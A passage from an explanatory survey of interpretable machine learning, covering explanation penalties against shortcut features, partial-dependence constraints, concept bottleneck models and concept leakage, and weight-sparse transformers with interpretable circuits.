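The best penalty depends on the shortcut. On the digits with grey squares, the gradient penalty reached 99.0 percent accuracy and CDEP 97.2 percent. In another experiment, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted for testing. Rieger and colleagues used CDEP to penalise the contributions of single pixels, which reveal colour but not shape. This raised accuracy from 0.2 to 31.0 percent, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2 percent. Even 31 percent is poor, because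 converting the images to grey makes the task easy.

CDEP can also increase a network's reliance on an input. On records of American defendants, an ordinary network wrongly flagged 47 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend, against 22 percent of the white ones. Removing race from the inputs barely changed these figures (44 and 23 percent), since other inputs, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Using CDEP to increase reliance on race and its interactions with other inputs lowered them to 39 and 20 percent, with similar overall accuracy. These are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of up to 4 points.

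Both penalties slow training. One pass through the digits took 4.7 seconds without a penalty, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 17.1 with CDEP. CDEP takes less computation than the gradient penalty when only the last layers are trained, as in the skin-cancer experiment.

### Matching a known curve

Engineers often know how an input affects the output, not only whether it matters. Concrete, for example, hardens quickly at first and then more slowly, so its strength grows roughly with the logarithm of its age. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) use this kind of knowledge in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*.

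The partial dependence of a model f on an input is its average prediction when that input has a given value:

PD(v) = (1/N) Σi f(v, other inputs of record i).

To calculate it for an age of 28 days, one sets the age in every record to 28, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the N predictions. Training minimises

(1 − λ) × mean squared error + λ × average of (PD(v) − h(v))²,

where h is the expected curve. For concrete, h(age) = φ0 ln(age) + φ1. The user supplies only the logarithmic shape. Training alternates between adjusting the network and adjusting φ0 and φ1.

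The average in the second term can run over the values of v that occur in the training data or over evenly spaced values, including values outside the data. Claes and colleagues compared these options by training networks only on concrete up to 15 days old and testing them on older samples. With evenly spaced ages, the error was close to that of networks trained on all ages. With only ages from the training data, the penalty helped little or increased the error. Results followed the same pattern for lakes and rivers, where networks predicted acidity from alkalinity and other features.

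The penalty also reduced the amount of data needed:

- In a simulated problem where the effects of two inputs multiply, constrained networks trained on 50 examples matched an unconstrained network trained on 300. Those with evenly spaced constraints did better still.
- In forecasting the swing of a damped pendulum, 25 recorded trajectories with the true curve as the constraint gave about the same error as 50 without it.
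- For concrete of all ages, the improvement was largest with 25 training samples and had disappeared by 100.

The constraint had almost no effect when the known relationship was a straight line, because an unconstrained network learned that from 50 examples. A wrong curve did little harm if it was roughly the right shape. The main drawback is computation, since each value of v requires running the network on all N records or a random sample of them.

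### Shortcuts nobody has identified

All three methods require someone to know what the network should ignore or what a curve should look like. The skin-cancer images contained another shortcut, rulers, which Rieger and colleagues had not penalised, and the networks trained with and without CDEP both used it. By a rough count, 13 percent of the malignant images showed a ruler or other measure, against 5 percent of the benign ones, because doctors often record the size of a lesion they believe is cancerous.

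The researchers noticed the rulers in heat maps, which highlight the pixels that contributed to a prediction. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can rely on noticing such things. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added an artificial signal to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

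To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They counted a network as flawed if more than 85 percent switched, and as normal if fewer than 10 percent switched for every signal. They then examined three kinds of explanation: heat maps, scores for concepts the user specifies in advance, and lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction.

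When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and concept scores revealed the tag and the stripes but did not reliably reveal the blur. When the signal was unknown and the images being explained did not contain it, no method reliably revealed the problem. Heat maps also raised false alarms, because they highlighted the tag whether or not the network used it. On dog photographs with a tag, the researchers scored how closely each heat map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Maps from flawed networks scored 0.71 to 0.88, depending on the method, and maps from normal networks scored 0.73 to 0.81.

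Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model. Among people not warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating for flawed classifiers was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among those who were warned, only people who saw concept scores rejected the flawed classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

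Ross and colleagues offer a partial solution: train a series of different models and have an expert choose among them. After training each network, they mark the inputs with the largest gradients as irrelevant and train another. On the digits with grey squares, the second network recovered normal accuracy without anyone marking the squares by hand. But some later networks began to use the squares again, and the expert still has to recognise which network uses the right inputs.

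Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, remove unknown shortcuts without looking for them. They consider a user who receives a trained network and has a few hundred clean examples, on which the predictions and explanations look correct. Whatever the network does not use on those examples may be a shortcut, so the method weakens it. It multiplies the output of each unit i by

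ci = E[ai²] / (E[ai²] + λ),

where E[ai²] is the unit's average squared output on the clean examples. With λ = 1, a unit whose average is 9 keeps 90 percent of its output. A unit with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1 percent, and one that is never active is switched off.

This fails when the network uses one unit for both the shortcut and a legitimate purpose. A second version therefore applies the same formula to directions in the space of the units' outputs. It uses principal component analysis to find the directions along which the outputs vary most on the clean examples.

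In one test, Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive film reviews used in training. When they added it to every test review, the original classifier was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Pruning along these directions raised accuracy on these reviews to 88.8 percent but lowered it on unaltered reviews from 92.4 to 90.1 percent.

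The results on images were less consistent. On images of skin lesions with patches, the method raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points but did not remove the network's reliance on patches. In one task with ordinary photographs, where pictures of mountain bikes had a grey frame, none of the methods tested improved accuracy on framed images. Retraining on clean skin images also left the reliance on patches almost unchanged. This makes sense, because a unit that responds only to patches is inactive on clean images, so training on them would not alter it.

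### Better explanations with the same reliance

A network can satisfy the explanation loss while still relying on the shortcut. Suppose a patch input is 0 or 1 in every image, and the network's output jumps when the input passes 0.5. The gradient is zero at 0 and 1, so the penalty is zero, yet adding a patch changes the prediction.

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) studied a small network with two inputs, one marked as irrelevant. The gradient for that input was near zero at every training point, but between the points the boundary between the two classes still varied with that input. Forcing the whole function to be smoother fixed this, although smoothing can reduce accuracy. The researchers instead change the marked inputs during training and require the prediction to stay correct. Random changes work poorly when there are many marked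 inputs, so they combine changes chosen to harm the prediction with the gradient penalty. This reduced the error rate by 20 to 90 percent compared with the best earlier method.

Partial dependence has a similar gap. Because it is an average, it can be flat for an input that affects every prediction, as the additive curves are for x1x2.

People can also exploit such gaps deliberately. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) added an explanation term to the loss to produce misleading heat maps. This fooled three common methods and reduced accuracy only slightly. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) shows that someone can alter a network to produce almost any chosen explanation while its class probabilities stay the same on all the data. According to *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*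 (2019), even if the network is unaltered, changes to an image that are too small to see can completely redraw its heat map while the output stays constant.

The same thing can happen unintentionally. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained classifiers to judge whether film reviews were positive, using reviews in which the relevant words were marked. Their penalty acted on attention, the weights that a language model uses to combine information from different words. The table shows F1 scores in percent and how well four measures of importance picked out the marked words, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Top-layer attention covers one layer, while the other three measures cover many.

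| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1, same source | F1, IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.2 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.9 |
| Strict limit on attention rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.2 |

Penalising top-layer attention greatly improved the measure of that attention but barely changed the others. The penalty did not reach the lower layers, which could still use the unmarked words. A strict limit on a measure that covers every layer changed what the classifier relied on, but accuracy fell on both kinds of review. The slight improvement on IMDB reviews in the second row therefore probably did not come from greater reliance on the marked words. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) also found that penalties on attention gave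 unreliable gains, raising average performance in only six to eight of 14 tasks, depending on the language model.

Some researchers have tried to make the penalised explanation more trustworthy. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) trains for explanations that do not change easily. *Right for Better Reasons* constrains influence functions instead of gradients. Influence functions estimate how training examples affect a prediction. Even with these methods, a model that scores well on the penalised measure may still rely on the shortcut.

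Changing the input is a more direct test. In the mole example, removing the patch lowers the first model's probability from 0.95 to 0.27 and leaves the second model's unchanged, whatever their heat maps look like. Adebayo and colleagues use the same kind of test when they count switched predictions. It works only if someone knows the shortcut and can add or remove it cleanly. A pasted patch that covers part of the lesion can change a prediction because it hides evidence the model should use.

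### When accuracy rises and when it falls

The penalty can raise accuracy sharply when the shortcut stops working, as on the digits whose grey squares became random, but it can lower accuracy when the test data contain the same shortcut. The grey squares raised accuracy on the training images from 98 to 99.6 percent, and a network that ignores them loses that gain. Similarly, deleting the asthma term would probably have lowered the pneumonia model's AUC on patients from the same hospitals.

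The skin-cancer results show both effects. No malignant image has a patch, so including the patched images in the test can only add false alarms. The ordinary network's F1 score stayed at 0.56, which suggests it almost never classified a patched lesion as malignant. CDEP's score fell from 0.61 to 0.60, so it apparently made a few more of these mistakes. It still did better overall because it was more accurate on the other images.

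Pruning can also stop a network from using clues that help when better evidence is missing. Linhardt and colleagues pruned a network that identified people with blond hair in photographs. The pruned network found more of the blond men and blond people wearing neckties, whom the original had often missed. But it found fewer of those who wore hats or appeared in blurred photographs, where the hair was hard to see and indirect clues had helped.

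This makes λ hard to choose. Validation data from the same source usually contain the same shortcut, so the setting that is most accurate on those data may leave the shortcut in place. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ1 until the prediction and explanation terms are about the same size. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger λ1 reduced the network to guessing. Linhardt and colleagues prune as strongly as they can without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on clean data, and suggest a limit of 1 to 5 percent.

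## Concept bottlenecks and leakage between concepts

An explanation penalty can stop a network from using the wrong pixels, but people usually explain their decisions with concepts. A radiologist, for example, justifies a diagnosis of arthritis by pointing to bone spurs or a narrow gap between the bones. A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen and named, then bases its final prediction on those concepts alone. Its training data include a label for every concept, so anyone can check how well each unit predicts its concept, whereas a pathway unit only takes its name from a database.

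### From input to concepts to output

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept network g turns the input x, such as an X-ray, into a score for each concept, and an output network f turns those scores into the prediction, f(g(x)). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) builds this from an ordinary network by giving one layer one unit per concept and adding a concept loss, which penalises each unit for differing from its concept's label.

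They compare three ways of training the two parts:

- **Independent.** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only after training.
- **Sequential.** g learns first. f then learns from g's predicted scores, including its mistakes.
- **Joint.** Both parts learn together, minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. With λ near zero, this is an ordinary network.

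A user can correct the finished model's concept scores. If a radiologist sees that the model has scored an artefact as a bone spur, she can change that score and run f again to get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated this on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts and a severity grade from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted concepts with the radiologists' values cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

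Such a correction shows how the prediction depends on a concept, but not how the concept affects the disease. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, so lowering the swelling score can lower the predicted grade even if treating the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

The second test used CUB, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the errors from 2020.

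| Model | Knee grade (root mean squared error) | Bird species (percent wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not increase error, and the sequential version matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the data. This is plausible because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the best bottleneck's error rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's. The network in the last row is a fairer comparison because it received the same concept labels but did not have to predict from those concepts alone. The bottleneck's error rate was 3.7 points higher than that network's.

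In newer results, the loss of accuracy seems to have disappeared. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) gave its models fewer than half of the groups of bird attributes. A joint bottleneck still identified 77.6 percent of the birds, against 77.4 percent for an ordinary network. It scored 91.1 percent on a dataset of animals, against the ordinary network's 91.6 percent, and 73.8 against 72.1 percent on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

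Another of their datasets, Shapes3D, gives reason for suspicion. It consists of computer-drawn rooms that each contain one object. The task was to name the object's shape, but the concepts described only its colour and size. Models that passed only yes-or-no concept values to the output got 29.7 percent right, not much better than guessing among four shapes, while the joint bottleneck got 100 percent right.

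### How a score for wings can reveal the species

The shape reached the output through the exact values of the concept scores. In an invented example, a model must tell sparrows from crows, which are equally common, and its only concept is "has wings". Both birds have wings, so the concept cannot separate them. The best prediction based only on whether a bird has wings is 50 percent for each, which gives a task loss of 0.693.

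Joint training can do better by giving sparrows a wing score of 0.93 and crows a score of 0.97. The output network then computes

z = 200 × (score − 0.95), probability of a crow = 1/(1 + e^−z).

z is −4 for a sparrow and 4 for a crow, so the predicted probability of a crow is 1.8 percent for the sparrow and 98.2 percent for the crow. The task loss falls to 0.018. The concept loss is only 0.021 higher than it would be with a score of 0.97 for every bird, so at λ = 1 the fall in task loss far outweighs the rise in concept loss. When a concept's score carries information other than the concept, as it does here, researchers call it *leakage*.

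The concept predictions look correct on inspection, because both scores are far above 0.5 and both birds have wings. The problem appears when a user corrects a score, because even a true correction can erase the information that the output relies on. If she confirms that a sparrow has wings by setting its score to 1, z becomes 10 and the model assigns a probability of 99.995 percent to crow.

Raising λ does not reliably prevent this. Scores of 0.969 and 0.970 would work just as well if the weight on the score were 8,000 instead of 200, and they would add almost nothing to the concept loss. A model can also leak information through which of two concepts it scores higher. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that scores "fur" slightly above "tail" for cats and slightly below it for dogs.

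Their experiments suggest that real models do something similar. They repeated the bird experiment and counted the photographs on which a model got all 112 concepts right. The independent bottleneck did so on 48.1 percent of photographs and a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01 on 0.1 percent, yet the joint model identified the species more accurately (82.1 against 72.8 percent). The average concept error doesn't show this difference. In the 2020 experiments it was 3.1 percent for the joint model, at the same λ, and 3.4 percent for the independent one. An average of 3.1 percent is three or four wrong concepts per photograph. The joint model apparently spread its mistakes over nearly every photograph, as one would expect if training had altered the concept scores to encode the species.

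### Two scores for leakage

The wing score leaked the target, the answer the model has to predict. A score can also leak another concept, for instance if "has wings" is slightly higher for birds with hooked beaks. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure for each kind of leakage.

Both measures use two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and the mutual information I(c; y) is the amount by which knowing c reduces it. Writing c for a concept's true label and ĉ for its learned score, the *concepts-task leakage* of concept i is

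CTL = max(0, [I(ĉi; y) − I(ci; y)] / H(y)).

The CTL is the information about the answer that the score holds and the true concept does not, divided by the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, knowing that a bird has wings does not help distinguish a sparrow from a crow, while knowing the score identifies the bird with certainty. The CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

The *interconcept leakage* between concepts i and j is

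ICL = max(0, I(ĉi; ĉj)/√(H(ĉi)H(ĉj)) − I(ci; cj)/√(H(ci)H(cj))).

Real concepts are often related, and a good model should reproduce that relation, so the second term is subtracted and only the excess counts as leakage. Suppose two concepts are independent and each is present half the time. If the first score takes a different value for each of the four combinations of the two concepts, and the second score takes two values, the ICL is 1/√2 − 0, or about 0.71. To summarise a model, Parisini and colleagues average the CTL over its concepts and the ICL over pairs of concepts.

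They then tested whether these averages predict what happens when a user corrects every concept. They trained a separate output network on the true concept labels to find the best accuracy those concepts allow, then subtracted the accuracy of the model's own output network when given the same labels. A large difference means that the model's output depended on something the corrections removed.

Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss and the CTL ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was always statistically significant. The correlation with the ICL ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and was significant on five datasets. With an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The CTL systematically outperformed the older score, but the ICL was slightly behind it on three datasets, although Parisini and colleagues write that both new scores systematically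 outperform it.

Ordinary accuracy figures do not reliably reveal leakage. Two of their models, trained with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, both predicted every concept and every answer correctly. When given the true concepts, the first lost no accuracy, while the second lost 67 percentage points.

The CTL measures one score at a time, so it could miss information that appears only when the "fur" and "tail" scores are compared. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the scores together. They train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts, and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. They measure leakage as the second classifier's improvement over the first. Their tests used mainly synthetic data, and some estimates were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information.

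Parisini and colleagues also used their leakage scores to find out what makes leakage worse. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts that the task needed, and in 7 of 9 when the output network was too simple to combine the concepts correctly. It also rose with weak concept supervision, and when the model passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, since unbounded scores leave more room for extra information. Raising λ reduced leakage to a minimum above zero, and beyond some point the models began to fail at the task.

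### What it costs to stop the leak

The crudest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before passing it to the output network. The sparrow and the crow then both score 1, so the concept no longer distinguishes them. Havasi and colleagues classified 79.5 percent of the birds correctly with binary concepts, against 82.7 percent for the best joint model. This small gap may understate the accuracy lost to rounding, because their binary models had a two-layer output network and the others had only a single layer.

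Part of the loss in accuracy came from predicting each concept separately, since such a model may assign some probability to an animal having both fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts in order, each from the input and the concepts before it. This raised accuracy to 81.7 percent, and the share of photographs with every concept right from 68.0 to 81.4 percent. However, training took about five times as long as for a joint model on the bird photographs, and about seven times as long on hospital records.

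Even binary concepts may leak information. Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found some leakage through them, while Parisini and colleagues say there can be none. The disagreement probably comes from the training method. If the output network is trained on predicted concepts, it can learn that a wrong "yes" for a certain concept tends to go with a certain species. It can't learn this from the true labels, because they don't contain those mistakes.

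Concept embeddings, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced in 2022, deal with the accuracy cost and leave the leak open. For each concept, the network computes two lists of numbers from the input, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and a probability p. The output network receives

p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻.

A correction sets p to 1 or 0 and so selects one of the lists. Because both lists come from the photograph, the selected one can still contain information about the species. Parisini and colleagues report that removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts barely changed the accuracy of such models, which means that the accuracy hardly depends on the concepts. In these models, unlike in ordinary bottlenecks, stricter concept supervision increased leakage between concepts.

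*Concept whitening*, from 2020, is meant to separate concepts geometrically. Havasi and colleagues describe it as a module that aligns a layer's space with chosen axes. It rescales and mixes the layer's values until they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then rotates them so that one axis lines up with each concept. Both steps are exactly reversible, so they remove no information. That should limit the loss of accuracy, but an axis can still carry information about the target. As with decorrelated shape functions, the values can still depend on one another nonlinearly. Decorrelating the axes is also wrong when the concepts themselves are correlated, as webbed feet and swimming are.

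Almudévar and colleagues argue that an ordinary bottleneck requires each unit to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information. They penalize this extra information directly, by predicting the unit from the concept label alone and increasing the penalty with the error. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

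On this scale, the wing scores of 0.93 and 0.97 correspond to unit values of 2.59 and 3.48. With the noise added, even the best output network could tell the two birds apart only 67 percent of the time. To reach 98 percent, the values would have to move to 1 and 5. The penalty for each bird, which is half the squared distance from 3, would rise from about 0.1 to 2.

Each cell of the table shows the resulting leakage into the concept layer, then the accuracy on the task, both in percent. To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose features that were not on the concept list, such as the colour of the wall, and calculated how much of the uncertainty about them the layer removed.

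| Model | Shapes3D | CIFAR-10 | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5 / 100.0 | 19.8 / 72.1 | 3.8 / 77.4 |
| Joint bottleneck | 18.1 / 100.0 | 18.5 / 73.8 | 3.8 / 77.6 |
| Concept embeddings | 15.8 / 100.0 | 27.2 / 73.1 | 3.9 / 77.5 |
| Weak penalty | 2.5 / 100.0 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 3.4 / 78.3 |
| Medium penalty | 0.2 / 32.2 | 18.1 / 70.8 | 2.8 / 77.4 |
| Strong penalty | 0.0 / 30.1 | 17.6 / 70.5 | 2.4 / 73.5 |

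The penalty barely affected how well the models predicted the concepts. On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty removed little leakage, and it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. On the bird dataset, the medium penalty appears to reduce leakage without lowering accuracy, but the leakage figures there vary by about 1 point between runs.

With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell from 18.1 to 2.5 percent, but the model still classified every shape correctly from a layer that was supposed to hold only colour and size. The measure covered the colours of the walls and floor but not the shape, which the model had to predict. A low leakage figure is therefore reassuring only if the measure covers the information the task requires.

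### Is leakage harmful?

All of these researchers consider leakage a defect because the listed concepts no longer account for the prediction. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the model encodes that information in the aggressiveness score, a doctor who corrects the score changes the recommendation for a reason unrelated to aggressiveness. They conclude that a task is unsuitable for this kind of model when its concept list is insufficient and nobody can extend it.

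Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that this would rule out most real tasks, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. He defends what he calls benign leakage, in which the leaked information must make up for what the concepts lack and stay separate from the part of the layer that a correction overwrites. To encourage both, he adds to the training loss the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. This trains the output network to use correct concepts well, whatever else it receives.

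The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird concepts. A hybrid model with one unit for each of these concepts and 500 units with no assigned meaning identified 73.3 percent of the birds. An independent bottleneck, which hardly leaks, identified 47.6 percent.

His case is strongest on corrections. The hybrid model and several other leaky models improved steadily as they received true concepts. Leakage therefore does not have to make corrections unreliable, although critics often say that it does, as in the sparrow example. It did spoil corrections in several models that he trained without the extra term.

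Better predictions after a user corrects a concept can still be misleading. Parisini and colleagues found that concept embeddings may learn to put more information about the answer into whichever list of numbers matches the true concept. Correcting the concept then improves the prediction partly because it selects the more informative list. This occurred on two of their five families of datasets. The problem does not apply to the hybrid model, whose concept units are single numbers.

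Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence on interpretability is weaker. He reports that common measures of it hardly fall. The hybrid model predicted its concepts about as well as the independent one, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. The two models also shared an average of 4.3 of the five largest output weights for each species, compared with 4.5 for two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points.

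Neither measure can detect the problem the critics describe. Concept accuracy was perfect in the model that lost 67 points after correction. Comparing the largest weights ignores the combined effect of the small ones, and 500 free units with small weights can outweigh five concepts with large ones. This happens often, because the free units raised accuracy by 26 percentage points. For at least a quarter of the birds, then, the listed concepts do not explain why the model got the species right.

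Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but says that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either when concepts are missing. This confuses explaining what makes a bird a crow with explaining why a model predicted "crow". The 22 concept values in a binary bottleneck fully explain its prediction, even a wrong one, because the prediction depends only on them, although they cannot explain what makes a bird a crow if the decisive feature is not among them. An auditor who wants to know why a model rejected an application needs an explanation of the prediction.

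The claim that accuracy requires leakage is true for some tasks and overstated for others. It is true on Shapes3D, where shape cannot be predicted from colour and size. But the same result supports the critics, because a user who sees "red, large" beside a correct prediction of "cylinder" learns nothing about how the model reached it.

The bird results are less clear. Parisini and colleagues also cut the list to 22 concepts, and an output network that received the true values identified 83.6 percent of the species, compared with 73.3 percent for the leaky model. Much of the independent bottleneck's shortfall may therefore come from mistakes in predicting the concepts and from its single-layer output network, rather than from gaps in the list. Some of the concept mistakes are unavoidable because the labels describe each species as a whole, including features that a particular photograph may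 not show.

The two sides also use the word "leakage" for two different designs. In the wing example, a score named after a human concept also carries extra information, so its name is misleading. In the hybrid model, separate, unnamed units carry the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga counts both as leakage, whereas Havasi and colleagues propose separate units as a remedy for it. In their version, the named concepts are binary, and up to 100 additional binary units carry whatever information is missing. On hospital records, models trained with part of the concept list responded to corrections exactly as well as one trained with the full list.

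Separate units also let a user measure how much the explanation leaves out. Havasi and colleagues estimate the share of the available information about the answer that the named concepts contain:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c and x).

A value of 1 means that the input x adds nothing beyond the concepts. Their model can also make each prediction without the unnamed units, by averaging over the values those units usually take for the given concepts. If the prediction stays the same, the named concepts are enough to explain it; otherwise, it also depended on the unnamed units.

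Leaked information may include shortcuts, a danger Espinosa Zarlenga does not dispute. Koh and colleagues tested this by pasting each bird species onto its own type of background, then changing the pairings for the test. An ordinary network got 62.7 percent of the test birds wrong, while the bottlenecks got 48 to 50 percent wrong. The bottlenecks probably did better because many species share each concept, which weakens the concept's link to any one background. The joint bottleneck did as well as the independent one, so any leakage through its scores did no visible harm in this test. The test would be harder for a hybrid model, because its free units could carry information about the background directly to the output.

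## Sparse weights and sparse activations in language models

Concept bottlenecks and pathway networks require someone to list the relevant concepts or pathways before training. Nobody has such a list for a language model, which must predict text on every subject. Researchers therefore limit how many connections the model can use and let training determine which ones. *Weight sparsity* makes nearly all the weights zero, so each unit has few connections. *Activation sparsity* lets only a few units be active on any one input. With either method, people have to work out after training what the units mean, and they may not succeed.

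The models are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Each place in the list is called a channel. Two kinds of layer read from the list and add their results to it. An MLP is an ordinary layer of hidden units, or neurons, that processes each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. It multiplies the query by every key, converts the results into shares that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions. Finally, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every possible next token.

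### Superposition and interference weights

Superposition, in which features share units, works well when features are rare. Suppose each of the three features in the earlier two-unit example is present in 1 percent of inputs, independently of the others. If only the second feature is present, a unit that reads the first receives −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so there is no error. An error occurs only when two features are present together, which happens on about 0.03 percent of inputs. Dropping the third feature would cause an error on 1 percent of inputs, so training can favor superposition.

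Superposition makes the weights harder to read. The tiny language model from the Transformer Circuits Thread has one layer, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 channels. Multiplying the weights that write tokens into the stream by the weights that read out the scores gives a direct weight from every token to every possible next token. These 16.8 million direct weights are computed from only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot improve one direct weight without altering others.

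This probably explains the large weight from "IN" to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The researchers measured the *effectiveness* of such weights (how much removing a weight changes the model's predictions) and their *helpfulness* (how much removing it raises the loss). The weight to "utions" is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model lower the score for "utions". Its remaining effect makes the predictions worse, so its helpfulness is negative. Researchers call irrelevant or harmful weights like this one *interference weights*.

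The model can still predict well because its parts make different mistakes. For example, when it predicts the final "E" of "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN", the direct route from the current token gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three. Someone who read only the largest weights in each part would therefore miss the correct token.

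Deleting the interference weights after training still leaves tens of millions of useful weights to interpret, even in a model with a single layer. The researchers extracted 4,096 features from the MLP and calculated the direct weights between all the tokens, positions and features, about 331 million weights. In a random sample, 47.6 percent of these weights lowered the loss on average. Keeping only the most effective 1 percent, roughly as many weights as the original model has, badly damaged the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that a different set of features would need far fewer weights.

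### Keeping one weight in a thousand

One can also train a model to have few weights in the first place. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with transformers that predict Python code. Their training repeats three steps:

1. Adjust all the weights with the usual algorithm.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
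3. Slightly reduce the share of weights to keep next time, until it reaches its target about halfway through training.

In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The number of connections is strictly limited but their location is not, whereas in a pathway network a database fixes both. A zeroed weight still receives an adjustment at every step and can return if the adjustment is large enough. Di Cecco had to prevent this when he turned a dense network into an additive one, but here it allows training to try other connections. Gao and colleagues also tested adjustable random gates, similar to those in Neural Interaction Transparency, but these gave a slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity.

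Their models also contain a separate dense table that adjusts the score of each possible next token based on the current token. It serves the same purpose as the direct weights in the tiny language model, but training can set each entry separately, so the entries do not interfere with one another. With this table, the sparse weights do not have to store how often one token follows another.

To test whether the models were easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, channels inside an attention head, and places where a layer reads from or writes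 to the residual stream, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them.

The search keeps the model's weights fixed and gives each node a gate that is either open or closed. It trains the gates to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each open gate. Closing a gate freezes the node at its average value over ordinary training text, so the node carries no information about the current input. The researchers kept the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

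They then checked each circuit by freezing everything outside it, which preserved performance on the task. This was expected because the search selected for it. Freezing only the circuit severely reduced performance, so the model does need these nodes.

### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit closes strings, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. The first MLP has one neuron that is positive for both opening tokens, `("` and `('`, and so detects a quotation mark. Another neuron is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, and so records its type.
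2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. Its query is always positive, so the head gives most of its attention to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the text. This raises the score of the matching closing mark.

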